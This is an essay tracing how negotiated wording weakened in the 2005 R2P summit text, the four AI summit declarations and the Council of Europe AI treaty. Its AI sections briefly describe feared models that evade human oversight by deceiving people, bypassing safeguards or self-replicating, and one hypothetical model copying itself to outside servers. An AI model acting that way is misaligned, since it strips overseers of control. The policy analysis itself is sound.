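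The draft's "obligation" covered only diplomatic, humanitarian and other peaceful means. Ping had already chosen the softer "shared responsibility" for sanctions and force, which the Council can impose under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Bolton replaced this with "we stand ready", and the leaders adopted the near-synonym "we are prepared". The adopted wording describes only the states' own willingness, which may change, whereas recognising a responsibility would have meant accepting a standard that others could hold them to.

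Neither "case-by-case" nor "manifestly failing" ("manifestly fail" in some copies) appears in the August draft or in Bolton's edits, so the negotiators added both between 30 August and the summit. "Case-by-case" still matches Bolton's reasoning, since he had written that the choice of measures "cannot be pre-determined in the abstract" and should stay with the Council. His edits do not explain "manifestly failing", because he had been content to keep "unwilling or unable". The new phrase sets a higher threshold in one respect, since the killing has often begun by the time everyone can see the failure. But it is easier to apply, because nobody has to prove what a government intended.

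The commitment of states to protect their own people became firmer. The draft placed responsibility for protection "first and foremost" with the state, which implied that others had a secondary responsibility. Bolton's version dropped this ranking, as did the final text, a change that *Whither the Responsibility to Protect?* (Bellamy, 2006) also records. The new wording states a government's duty to its own people more plainly, but weakens the suggestion that anyone else has the same duty to them. The leaders also wrote that they "will act in accordance with" this responsibility, where the draft had only "agree to act".

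Bolton lost on several points. He wanted to delete "incitement" because the First Amendment protects free speech in the United States, and to add "economic" to the list of peaceful means, but the negotiators did neither. He also thought the text should not rule out action without the Council's authorisation, for instance where a state had a claim to self-defence, but neither his edits nor anyone else's removed the words "through the Security Council".

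Lawyers have disagreed about whether those words rule out acting without the Security Council. Kenneth Anderson, a law professor who had advised an American task force on UN reform, wrote in Opinio Juris' *R2P in the UN 2005 Reform Summit Document* that lawyers at the State Department and elsewhere had told him paragraph 139 only recommended going through the Council. He thought the paragraph looked like "a carefully crafted set of limitations" by countries unhappy about Kosovo, and that most of the negotiators had believed they were ruling out force without the Council's approval.

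The resolution could not bind anyone, but Bolton may have argued so hard over "obligation" because of its possible effect on customary international law, the unwritten rules that come from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. If governments repeatedly sign texts acknowledging an obligation, a lawyer can later cite those texts as evidence of that belief. Anderson agreed with a reader who suggested that fear of creating custom lay behind the hedging in paragraph 139. They were discussing a right to intervene, but the same worry applies to a duty.

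Negotiators also weakened or dropped two other proposals. The August draft's next paragraph invited the permanent members to refrain from using the veto in cases involving the four crimes. India proposed that they commit to this, but Bellamy notes that the permanent members rejected the idea. Paragraphs 138 and 139 do not mention the veto. On the 2001 commission's tests for military force, the draft by August recognised only "the need to continue discussing principles for the use of force". Evans regards their omission as the summit's most important departure from the commission's report.

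### Two kinds of sovereignty

Edward Luck, the first UN special adviser on R2P, thought the reluctance over it was only partly due to developing countries protecting their sovereignty, the explanation observers often gave. In *Sovereignty, Choice, and the Responsibility to Protect* (2009), he distinguished territorial sovereignty, which former colonies tended to care about most, from decision-making sovereignty, which mattered more to some powerful states, above all the United States.

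A government worried about its territory wants to limit what outsiders *may* do to it, while one worried about its freedom of choice wants to limit what it *must* do for others.

Egypt stated the territorial objection most clearly. In April 2005 its ambassador, Maged Abdelaziz, told other delegations that R2P conflicted with the Charter's principles on force, sovereignty and non-interference. "It would allow the strong to judge the weak", he said. In June the foreign ministers of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states, noted similarities between the new expression and "humanitarian intervention". They asked for a study of what it would mean for non-interference and territorial integrity. Luck found these fears understandable, since colonial powers had often justified their rule in moral terms.

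In the same letter, Bolton rejected this objection, denying that non-intervention could stop the Security Council from acting inside a country. He worried that the text might commit the United States in advance. He wrote that the Charter had never legally obliged Council members to support enforcement action. Luck thought that this was historically accurate, and that other countries with capable armies quietly shared Bolton's reservations because they did not want a multilateral body to decide where their troops would go.

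China and Russia mostly insisted that the Security Council must decide on any enforcement action under the existing Charter rules. This protected their sovereignty in two ways, since each could veto an intervention against itself or a friendly government, and neither could be made to join one. According to Bellamy, both refused any change to the rules on the use of force.

Luck showed how the final text addressed each concern. For governments worried about interference, it emphasises peaceful means, describes outside involvement with the words "encourage", "help" and "assist", and allows force only in accordance with the Charter. For governments worried about their freedom of choice, it includes the qualifiers "prepared", "case-by-case" and "as appropriate".

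Many governments did not fit the tendencies Luck described. Evans recalls a small group of developing countries, joined by Russia, resisting almost to the end. But he gives most of the credit for the agreement to sub-Saharan African states, led by South Africa, which told other developing countries that indifference to mass atrocities was a greater sin than intervention. Important Latin American countries also accepted limits on sovereignty, and the Canadian prime minister, Paul Martin, personally lobbied wavering leaders, notably India's.

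Four years later, a critic concerned mainly with national sovereignty borrowed Bolton's argument. Miguel d'Escoto Brockmann of Nicaragua, then president of the General Assembly, had arranged a debate for which his office's *Concept note on responsibility to protect populations* (2009) was the background paper. The note warned that R2P must not become a "jemmy in the door of national sovereignty". Yet it also said that Bolton had "stated accurately" that the commitment was not legal in character. It counted at least four qualifiers in the sentence on the Security Council ("are prepared", "case-by-case", "as appropriate" and "in accordance with the Charter") and concluded that no legally binding commitment existed.

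Most governments did not want to reopen the agreement. In the UN General Assembly in July 2009, Egypt, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, promised to take an active part in discussing how to implement the 2005 paragraphs. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect (2020), an advocacy organisation, reported that participants in the debate agreed almost unanimously that the next task was implementation. Egypt had opposed the whole idea in 2005, so its statement on behalf of a movement that now accepted the text suggests that the qualifiers had reassured at least some of the objectors.

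### Why the list stopped at four crimes

Ping later said the breakthrough in the negotiations came when Pakistan's ambassador suggested tying R2P to specific crimes. Earlier formulas were looser. The 2004 panel had written of genocide and "other large-scale killing", ethnic cleansing and serious violations of humanitarian law. A government fighting an insurgency could easily imagine others applying "large-scale killing" to its own campaign.

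Luck explained that a closed list was easier to accept because no government claims that sovereignty entitles it to commit genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing or crimes against humanity. A promise not to commit them therefore takes away no freedom that a government would admit to wanting. "There is no caucus for genocide", he wrote. Three of the four terms, all but ethnic cleansing, were also well established in international law. African governments had already accepted those three in the African Union's founding treaty, which lets the Union intervene in a member state over such crimes. The treaty reserves that decision for the Union's assembly, just as the summit text leaves the decision on enforcement to the Security Council.

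The limit also excluded from R2P other emergencies that outsiders might have used as a reason to intervene, such as a famine or a coup, unless they involved one of the four crimes.

Bolton's proposal to add "other large-scale atrocities" would have reopened the list of crimes. He wanted to avoid legalistic debates about whether a particular massacre counted as genocide, and to make clear that the text did not cover every isolated war crime. But governments that had accepted the responsibility to protect because the crimes were specific were unlikely to welcome a category that no treaty defined. The negotiators left the phrase out, and governments can still argue at length about whether a situation meets one of the four definitions.

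### The dispute over "R2P lite"

Some supporters of R2P called the outcome "R2P lite". Bellamy divided the problem into "future Rwandas", in which states that could stop the killing do not want to, and "future Kosovos", in which the Council is deadlocked. He thought the agreement would do little about either and might make it harder to reach consensus on intervention. The United States and the African Union had helped to produce the agreement, but each had changed what R2P meant.

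Pollentine traced the negotiations through interviews and documents, and called the result "more cosmetic than transformational". He thought the design of the negotiating process did more to produce agreement than any gradual acceptance of the idea. He also asked what behaviour would count as complying with it. It is hard to tell when a government has broken the sentence on the Security Council, because one that considers a massacre and decides not to act has still treated it "on a case-by-case basis".

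Luck replied by asking what stronger result the critics could have hoped for from negotiators who all led sovereign states. He doubted that any human rights or humanitarian convention of the previous sixty years had stronger enforcement or a better guarantee of a response. He thought R2P's main effect might be on how governments understood their own interests. Rules for the Security Council would make little difference unless influential states changed their views, and would hardly be needed if they did.

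*International Responsibility as Solidarity* (2015) offers a further defence of the weak wording. It describes how the negotiations shifted attention from governments that kill their own people to governments that need help against armed groups. The qualifiers left the harder problem for the Council to settle in future cases. That made broad agreement possible, and states could then present peacekeeping missions with strong mandates to protect civilians as R2P in practice, usually with the host government's consent. The drawback of this shift was that governments had often committed the crimes that prompted the debate.

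The drafts mostly support Luck's view. Negotiators considered stronger wording in August, but the United States, the most powerful state in the negotiation, refused it. The permanent members also rejected restraint on the veto, which would have addressed Bellamy's second problem more directly than any change of verb. But the United States accepted a text that was stronger than its own edits in several places, including the unqualified "responsibility" and the reference to incitement. So there was some room for firmer language, though probably not enough to restore "obligation".

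Luck's comparison with human rights conventions is less convincing. The Genocide Convention does not guarantee a military response either, but it creates a legal duty to prevent genocide. It also allowed The Gambia to take Myanmar to court, whereas nobody can sue a state under paragraphs 138 and 139.

### Libya, Syria and the record since

Governments have used the language often. According to a compilation by the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect (2016), Brazil told a UN meeting in 2016 that the Security Council had referred to the responsibility to protect in 50 resolutions since 2005, 13 of them in the previous year. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect (2022) reported that the UN Human Rights Council had done so in 71 resolutions between 2008 and October 2022. These counts measure how often the phrase is used more than how governments act. The 2022 paper also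 named Cameroon, China, Eritrea and the United Arab Emirates as Human Rights Council members potentially responsible for atrocities at home or abroad.

Libya was the first big test of the clause on force. In February 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's forces fired on protesters, and an uprising became a civil war. The Security Council reminded the Libyan authorities of their responsibility to protect their population, imposed sanctions and referred the situation to the International Criminal Court. On 17 March it authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians. Ten members voted in favour and five abstained, including Russia and China. The Council acted within about a month, although the 2005 text did not oblige anyone to act.

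NATO's air campaign continued until rebels overthrew and killed Gaddafi in October. Russia, China and several other governments complained that NATO had used a mandate for protecting civilians to bring down a government. This was close to what Egypt had warned about in 2005. The Oxford Research Group dates much of the growing controversy over R2P to the Libyan operation.

The effects showed almost at once in Syria, where the government was also killing protesters. On 4 October 2011 Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution that condemned the violence, and Russia's ambassador told the Council that it could not consider Syria separately from the Libyan experience. Russia later vetoed more than a dozen other drafts on Syria, many of them with China. The war killed hundreds of thousands of people. The Council was deadlocked in the way Bellamy described, and the 2005 agreement gave other states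 no way to act without it.

The August draft might not have saved anyone in Syria. Its "obligation" applied to peaceful means, and like the adopted text, it required any use of force to go "through the Security Council", where Russia had a veto. Its paragraph on the veto only invited restraint, so a Russian veto would have been more embarrassing but still lawful. On Syria, the critics were right about what the adopted text could not do, and Luck was right that the wording lost in 2005 was not the main obstacle.

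The absence of agreed tests for the use of force may have mattered more, especially in Libya. Much of the dispute there concerned NATO's motive and whether its campaign was proportionate to the aim of protecting civilians, and both questions were on the 2001 commission's list. Agreed tests would have given the governments that abstained something more exact to demand before the vote and to cite afterwards, though they would not have settled the dispute, since NATO would have applied them to itself.

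Evans still rejects the criticism that the summit text fell short of what the commission achieved. His verdict deserves some caution because he helped invent R2P. He concedes that the wording of the two paragraphs is "an almost impenetrable dog's breakfast" and that R2P is still a work in progress in the hardest cases. His main claim is that no other approach to mass atrocities seems remotely capable of winning worldwide agreement.

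António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, also defended the commitment in a statement to the General Assembly on 6 July 2026, but said states had failed to live up to it. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for stronger action to prevent mass atrocities* (2026) quotes him as saying that early warning signs are too often ignored and responses are often "too little, too late". He said there were more than 120 conflicts in 2025. According to WAM's *Guterres urges stronger action on ‘Responsibility to Protect’ amid rising global conflicts* (2026), his latest report urges governments to appoint officials responsible for preventing atrocities and build national prevention programmes. Successful prevention is hard to count, so the public record probably makes R2P look somewhat less effective than it has been.

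The veto has not changed since 2005. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) lists several ceasefire resolutions on Gaza among the texts that permanent members have blocked in recent years. The General Assembly now holds a debate after a veto, as it did on 1 October 2026, but it cannot overturn the veto.

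## The AI summit declarations, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments held four summits on AI, at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul, in Paris and in New Delhi. According to TIME, the summits began as a forum for governments to coordinate action on threats from advanced AI. Each produced at least one political declaration, the same kind of text as the 2005 commitment on the Responsibility to Protect (R2P). At Bletchley Park, 28 countries warned of catastrophic harm. Twenty-six of them later endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which does not contain the word "risk".

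### What Bletchley commits its signatories to do

The Bletchley signatories included the United States, China and the European Union, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The full text is in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It focuses mainly on "frontier" AI, chiefly general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day.

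The warning is a single sentence: "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Just before it, the governments name two sources of danger, deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control", the latter meaning that a system might not do what people intended. They also say they are especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

That sentence has no actor and records only an opinion, so it doesn't require anyone to do anything. In the next sentence, the governments affirm that it is "especially urgent" to understand these risks and how to address them. They make their promise a paragraph later, where they "resolve to intensify and sustain" their cooperation on frontier AI to "identify, understand and as appropriate act".

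"Resolve" is a fairly strong verb for a political declaration, but the governments at Bletchley Park resolved only to cooperate. Action is one purpose of that cooperation, and "as appropriate" lets each government decide whether it is time to act. A government that attends the next summit and funds some research has arguably done everything it resolved to do. The declaration contains no promise to prevent a catastrophe, unlike the Genocide Convention, whose parties undertook to prevent genocide.

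The rest of the declaration gives governments similar freedom. Its agenda has two parts, a shared scientific understanding of the risks and "respective risk-based policies" in each country. It says twice that approaches may depend on "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", which leaves each country free to choose its own. "As appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times in total. The declaration uses "should" for countries only once, to say that they should consider the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. It says that companies developing frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, but the governments only "encourage" them to be open about their plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities.

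A government that learns of a model copying itself onto outside servers could endorse the Bletchley Declaration and still tell nobody. Other governments could complain that it was not cooperating in the spirit of the text, but not that it had failed to send a required notice.

The declaration contains no statement that it is legally non-binding, but a lawyer would have little trouble classifying it as political because it has no parties, no articles and no provision for ratification or entry into force.

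On the second day of the summit, a smaller group of ten countries and the European Union discussed the testing of advanced models with leading AI companies. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants, and China is not among them. The same group later signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul. So from the beginning, a wide group that included China agreed to one text, while a narrower group made up mostly of American allies cooperated more closely.

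### Seoul replaces "catastrophic" with "severe"

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the three texts that governments agreed there. Leaders endorsed a short declaration and an annex on the science of AI safety. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union endorsed a longer statement the next day. The word "catastrophic" does not appear in any of the three texts.

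The leaders treated safety as one of three related goals, alongside innovation and inclusivity, and wrote only of a "broad range of risks". Most of what Seoul added is in the ministers' statement. It uses the term "severe risks" and describes two kinds of capability that could pose them:

- A model might meaningfully help non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons.
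- A model might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting around its safeguards, or replicating itself without human permission.

The ministers used "severe", a milder word than "catastrophic", but they described the risks they feared more precisely than the Bletchley signatories had. Their two examples, one of misuse and one of loss of human control, both fall within the usual meaning of catastrophic AI risk.

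The ministers also introduced the idea of a risk threshold, the level at which the risk from a model would be severe without appropriate safeguards. If governments agreed on a threshold, they could test a model against it, which they can't do with a warning about potential harm. For instance, they might decide that a model crosses the threshold if it can guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent.

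The ministers did not agree on any thresholds. They "plan to collaborate" with companies, researchers and civil society to identify them, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. A government could comply fully with this text and still have no threshold, or even a proposal for one, by that summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* used firmer wording, announcing that 27 nations "commit to work together on severe AI risks".

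The ministers used their firmest language for models that can act with a high degree of independence. They "acknowledge the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment of such models", where misalignment means that a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. No other government text from the four summits comes closer to a duty to prevent. But the ministers only recorded their opinion that prevention is necessary, and did not say who must do it.

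The ministers also affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the treaties on chemical and biological weapons and with Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep such weapons from non-state actors. The phrase "in accordance with each state's obligations" refers to duties that already bound the states concerned, and the ministers added nothing to them.

China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the statement, according to MLex (2024). Brazil and Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley text, did not join either, while Mexico and New Zealand did. The statement contains the most detailed description of severe AI risk that governments produced at any of the summits, but it lacks the support of one of the two leading AI powers.

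### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies agreed to a separate set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai. The full text is in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

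Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the summit in France, with thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The company would explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples, and describe how it planned to keep risks below them. If no safeguards could do so, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

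Governments did not promise to abstain from anything at any of the four summits, so the strongest language came from the companies, and it was also more specific than anything the ministers wrote. The companies had to produce a document by a deadline, and their commitments state that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached.

The companies kept most of the important decisions. They set their own thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and continue developing a model only "if they assess" that the remaining risks are low enough. A company that sets its thresholds high enough may never have to stop development. Companies can also withhold information from the public if disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. Their approaches "may evolve", provided they explain the changes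 publicly. The arrangement resembles the national climate plans under the Paris Agreement, in which each party chooses the content of its plan within a fixed procedure.

The companies "undertake" to develop their models responsibly. The International Court of Justice read the same verb in the Genocide Convention as creating a legal duty, but it does not create one here because the companies are not states, they were not making a treaty, and the same sentence calls the commitments voluntary.

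After the Seoul summit, companies were supposed to set their own thresholds, and governments were supposed to develop proposals for common ones. Both were due by the Paris summit.

### Paris drops the thresholds

France and India co-chaired the third meeting, the AI Action Summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is the version that EU governments received for adoption three days before the summit opened. The statement's priorities include access to AI in poorer countries, innovation, jobs and the environment. A footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI.

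The word "risks" appears once, in a promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity", which concerns matters such as false or misleading content. The signatories praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. The text does not mention biological weapons, loss of control, or the threshold proposals that ministers had hoped to have ready for this summit.

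Governments did agree on some concrete work in the Paris statement, but none of it addresses severe risks. Participants launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest and welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use. They also reaffirmed their commitment to start a global dialogue and a scientific panel on AI through the United Nations.

Business Standard (2025) counted 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union as signatories. Climate Action later counted 61 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives a total of 64. China signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

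The two governments gave different reasons. The United States warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), an AFP report in Khaleej Times. The statement required no regulation, but its signatories wanted more coordination in international governance and wanted to avoid "market concentration", a sensitive subject for the United States, whose companies dominate the industry.

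A British government spokesperson said at the time that the statement did not provide enough practical clarity on global governance or sufficiently address harder questions about national security. If so, Britain refused to sign partly because the statement did too little. But a year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is no clearer on governance and does not mention national security, so the stated objection probably does not fully explain the refusal.

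### The New Delhi text

The AI Impact Summit, in February 2026, was the first of the four summits to be held in the Global South (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). India wanted to widen the agenda beyond frontier risks to include economic development and practical uses of AI, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

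The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) gives the text and lists its endorsers. The words "risk", "safety", "harm" and "catastrophic" do not appear in the declaration. The nearest equivalent is a passage on security, which is comparable to a sentence in the Bletchley Declaration. In 2023 governments called it "especially urgent" to better understand the potential risks and the "actions to address them". In 2026 they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The later wording replaces the risks with "security aspects", omits the actions, and describes the work as still important rather than especially urgent.

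In the New Delhi declaration, the endorsers recognise the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". They mostly "take note of" or "recognize" projects that others have developed, such as the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of technical tools and good practice. "Voluntary" appears ten times in the text and "non-binding" three times. New Delhi is also the first summit at which governments put "national sovereignty" in the declaration itself. They promise to respect it while working towards a shared understanding of how AI can serve humanity.

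#### Did a late clause bring in the United States?

According to several press reports, disputes over wording delayed the summit's close by a day, until negotiators added a clause making the text voluntary and non-binding. *El mundo se da la mano para establecer límites* (2026), in the Ecuadorian newspaper Expreso, claims that this clause won over twelve countries, including the United States. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 (2026) gives much the same account and attributes it to the Spanish news agency EFE.

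The Indian government did release the declaration a day later than it had expected, on Saturday 21 February. But India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, gave another reason for the delay, saying there was "huge consensus" and that "we are just trying to maximise the number" of signatories, according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026). He had more than 70 at that point and hoped for more than 80.

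The drafts support the minister's explanation, though he might well prefer it to admitting a dispute. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated 10 February, already has the words "voluntary and non-binding" everywhere the final version does. So does the copy of 13 February in the Council's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026). Apart from the list of endorsers, the later changes only correct spelling and grammar, such as "complimentarily" to "complementarity". Negotiators therefore cannot have added "voluntary and non-binding" on 20 or 21 February to break a deadlock.

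The European Union had expected any declaration to be non-binding. The European Commission intended to discuss a possible declaration under the "NBI procedure", which is for non-binding instruments, according to the title of the Council of the EU's *Commission’s intention to enter into discussions* (2026), dated 15 January.

Speaking of a single clause is also misleading, because the words describe particular projects in the declaration, and the conclusion refers to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles". No sentence states that the declaration as a whole creates no legal duties, although the State Department recommends such a statement for non-binding documents. The statement is hardly necessary here, since the declaration contains almost nothing that could be a duty.

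Expreso is also unreliable on the declaration's content, wrongly reporting that it requires human oversight of decisions in justice, health and credit. AFP's reports do not mention twelve hold-outs.

The wording may still have mattered to the United States. The Council described the 10 February version as "revised", so someone could have asked for these words earlier. The United States endorsed the text, having refused to endorse the one in Paris. On the Friday, the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, had told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He could endorse the declaration the next day without contradicting himself, because it did not set up any global governance.

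#### How many endorsed it

The Indian government counted 88 endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration on 21 February and 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) correctly reported that the first 88 were 86 countries and two international organisations. Headlines about "88 countries" wrongly included those two organisations, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (a UN agency).

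The government's magazine New India Samachar (2026) still gave the total as 91 in March. A list from India's Ministry of External Affairs also includes Colombia, and its numbering suggests a total of 92, made up of 90 countries and the two organisations.

### What became of "catastrophic"

The table lists the six main texts. The third column gives the strongest wording on catastrophic or severe harm, and "none" means the signatories did not address such harm.

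| Text | Endorsed by | Strongest wording on catastrophic or severe harm | Who is to act | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand later | "resolve" to cooperate and "as appropriate act" | Governments together | Another summit in 2024 |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | None; leaders "support" safety institutes | Governments and their institutes | A planned network of institutes; summit in France |
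| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | "plan to collaborate" on thresholds | Governments, with companies, researchers and civil society | Proposals hoped for before the summit in France |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first | "commit not to develop or deploy" if risks stay above the threshold | Each company | A published framework by the summit in France |
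| Paris statement, February 2025 | 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission on a later count | None | Nobody | Other international meetings; a UN dialogue and panel |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | About 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | None | Nobody | "continued cooperation" |

The word "catastrophic" appears once in the Bletchley Declaration and in none of the later texts. In Seoul, ministers and companies still addressed catastrophic risk, but they used the word "severe" and tied it to particular capabilities and to the idea of a threshold. The Paris statement does not discuss the subject and is connected to it only by a reference to earlier voluntary commitments. The New Delhi declaration does not include that reference.

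The change from "catastrophic" to "severe" therefore mattered less than the change from the Seoul terms to the Paris statement nine months later. A government that disliked alarming language could accept the Seoul terms and still discuss biological weapons and self-replicating models. The Paris statement gave it no opening to discuss either.

### Did wider membership weaken the language?

Critics of the summits' language have a strong case. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation often critical of the industry, told AFP that the New Delhi summit had produced "another round of generic voluntary promises". She thought the American signature showed that the AI industry approved of the agenda. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) gives a more favourable account of that agenda, describing a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading the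 benefits of AI.

It is harder to show that growing membership caused the language to fade. Between Bletchley Park and New Delhi, the number of countries rose from 28 to about 90 and the explicit warning disappeared. But the word "catastrophic" had already disappeared in Seoul, where the ministers' group was one country smaller than at Bletchley Park. Newcomers also cannot fully explain the New Delhi text, because every Bletchley signatory except Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed it, including Britain, which had organised the first summit around these risks.

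Two other changes could each have led to the removal of the language on severe risks, even without new members. The hosts of the last two summits wanted to talk about investment, access and development. The American government that had endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts left office in January 2025, and its successor refused to sign in Paris. The published texts do not show who asked for which changes, and the surviving New Delhi drafts start too late in the negotiations to show this either. For the 2005 World Summit, by contrast, Bolton's letter lets readers match a change of wording to the government that wanted it.

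Defenders of the summits can point first to their membership. The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley warning, and both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, along with Russia and Iran. This is a diplomatic achievement, but its value depends on what the countries agreed to. The New Delhi declaration contains no agreement on catastrophic risk, so a future negotiator could not cite it as evidence that 90 countries accept there is a problem. The Bletchley Declaration is still the better text to cite, even though only a third as many countries endorsed it.

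There is a good case that the summits had produced a shared vocabulary by Seoul. The companies' definition of frontier AI there closely follows the one governments had used at Bletchley Park, and the ministers' account of severe risks gave regulators and developers a common list of dangers to test for. Governments did not use "frontier" or "threshold" in the Paris or New Delhi texts, so the vocabulary survived mainly outside the declarations.

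Safety institutes and the International AI Safety Report are probably the best evidence in the summits' favour. After Bletchley, ministers told the UK Parliament that Britain had launched the world's first AI Safety Institute, to test advanced models and study their safety. They also announced a report on the state of the science under Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher. An interim version was ready for Seoul, where leaders backed the creation of more institutes and stated their ambition for an international network. Ministers there resolved to work together on future reports, and the first full edition came out in January 2025.

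None of this required a legal duty, though governments might not have done it so quickly without a summit to prepare for. But the Bletchley Declaration mentions neither the institute nor the report, both of which the British government started itself. The group that promoted the institutes in Seoul had only eleven members, and neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration refers to the institutes or the report. The summits seem to have helped most when a few willing governments used them to start something, and the declarations signed by many countries contributed little to that.

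Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, took a position between the two sides after New Delhi. He told AFP that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that the most important thing was to have any at all. He wanted countries to build on them with binding law that would protect their people from unacceptable risks. Countries could base such law on the Seoul ministers' statement, which at least identifies some of the risks and proposes a way to measure them, but the New Delhi declaration would give them very little to start from. The next summit is due in Geneva in 2027.

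## The Council of Europe's treaty on AI

When Russell called for binding law in February 2026, governments had already written one treaty on AI. It came from the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the European Union and works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its Committee of Ministers adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit, and opened it for signature on 5 September. A framework convention sets out general duties and leaves the details to national law or later agreements.

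The Council of Europe (2024) published a treaty, with parties, numbered articles and rules on ratification. As with the Paris Agreement, its status as a treaty does not determine how much each clause requires. The Council's member states negotiated it with the European Union and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. China did not take part.

The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) lists the Bletchley Declaration among the texts that inspired the negotiators. The treaty does not repeat the declaration's warning of catastrophic harm or use the word "catastrophic".

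### "Adopt or maintain"

Most of the main articles begin "Each Party shall adopt or maintain measures". This is a legal duty, but "maintain" lets a government meet it with laws it already has. The treaty's explanatory report, which is not an authoritative interpretation, describes new and existing measures as potentially "equally sufficient" and counts non-binding guidance and circulars as measures. A government that examines its laws in good faith and finds them adequate can therefore join without changing anything.

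The articles also differ in what the measures must achieve:

- Under Article 4, they must "ensure" that AI activities are consistent with obligations to protect human rights.
- Under Article 5, they must only "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions.
- Under Article 12, each party takes measures "as appropriate" to "promote" the reliability of AI systems.
- Under Article 25, the parties "are encouraged" to strengthen cooperation to prevent and mitigate harm.

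Article 4 is the firmest of these. The explanatory report describes the duty behind it, to bring domestic law into line with a state's human rights obligations, as an obligation of result. But the report also states that the treaty is not meant to create new human rights obligations, so Article 4 mostly applies the parties' existing obligations to AI. The sentence on joint prevention is hortatory, although it is in the treaty's operative text.

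### What changed between the drafts

Three drafts show how the wording developed. In June 2022, the negotiating committee's chair proposed the first, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2022). In January 2023, the chair produced a second version, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023). The third draft, from the Council of Europe (2023), records governments' positions in December 2023, with square brackets and rival options where they disagreed.

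| Subject | June 2022 | January 2023 | December 2023 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Covered | Covered | Three options | Each party chooses how to address their risks |
| National security | No general exception | No general exception | Four options | A party need not apply the treaty |
| National defence | Excluded | Excluded | Exclusion proposed | Excluded |
| Bans | Some practices "shall be banned" | "provide for the possibility" of a moratorium or ban | "put in place mechanisms" for a moratorium, ban or other measures | "assess the need for" a moratorium, ban or other measures |
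| Safety | "ensure" adequate safety requirements | The same duty, in its own article | Wording disputed | No safety duty; "promote" reliability "as appropriate" |
| Public health | Measures aimed at preventing unlawful harm to it | "necessary measures" to preserve it | Measures to preserve it | Mentioned only in the preamble |

The wording in almost every row becomes weaker from left to right. But the chair wrote the first two drafts, and no government had agreed to them, so the comparison shows more about what governments declined to accept than about what they gave up.

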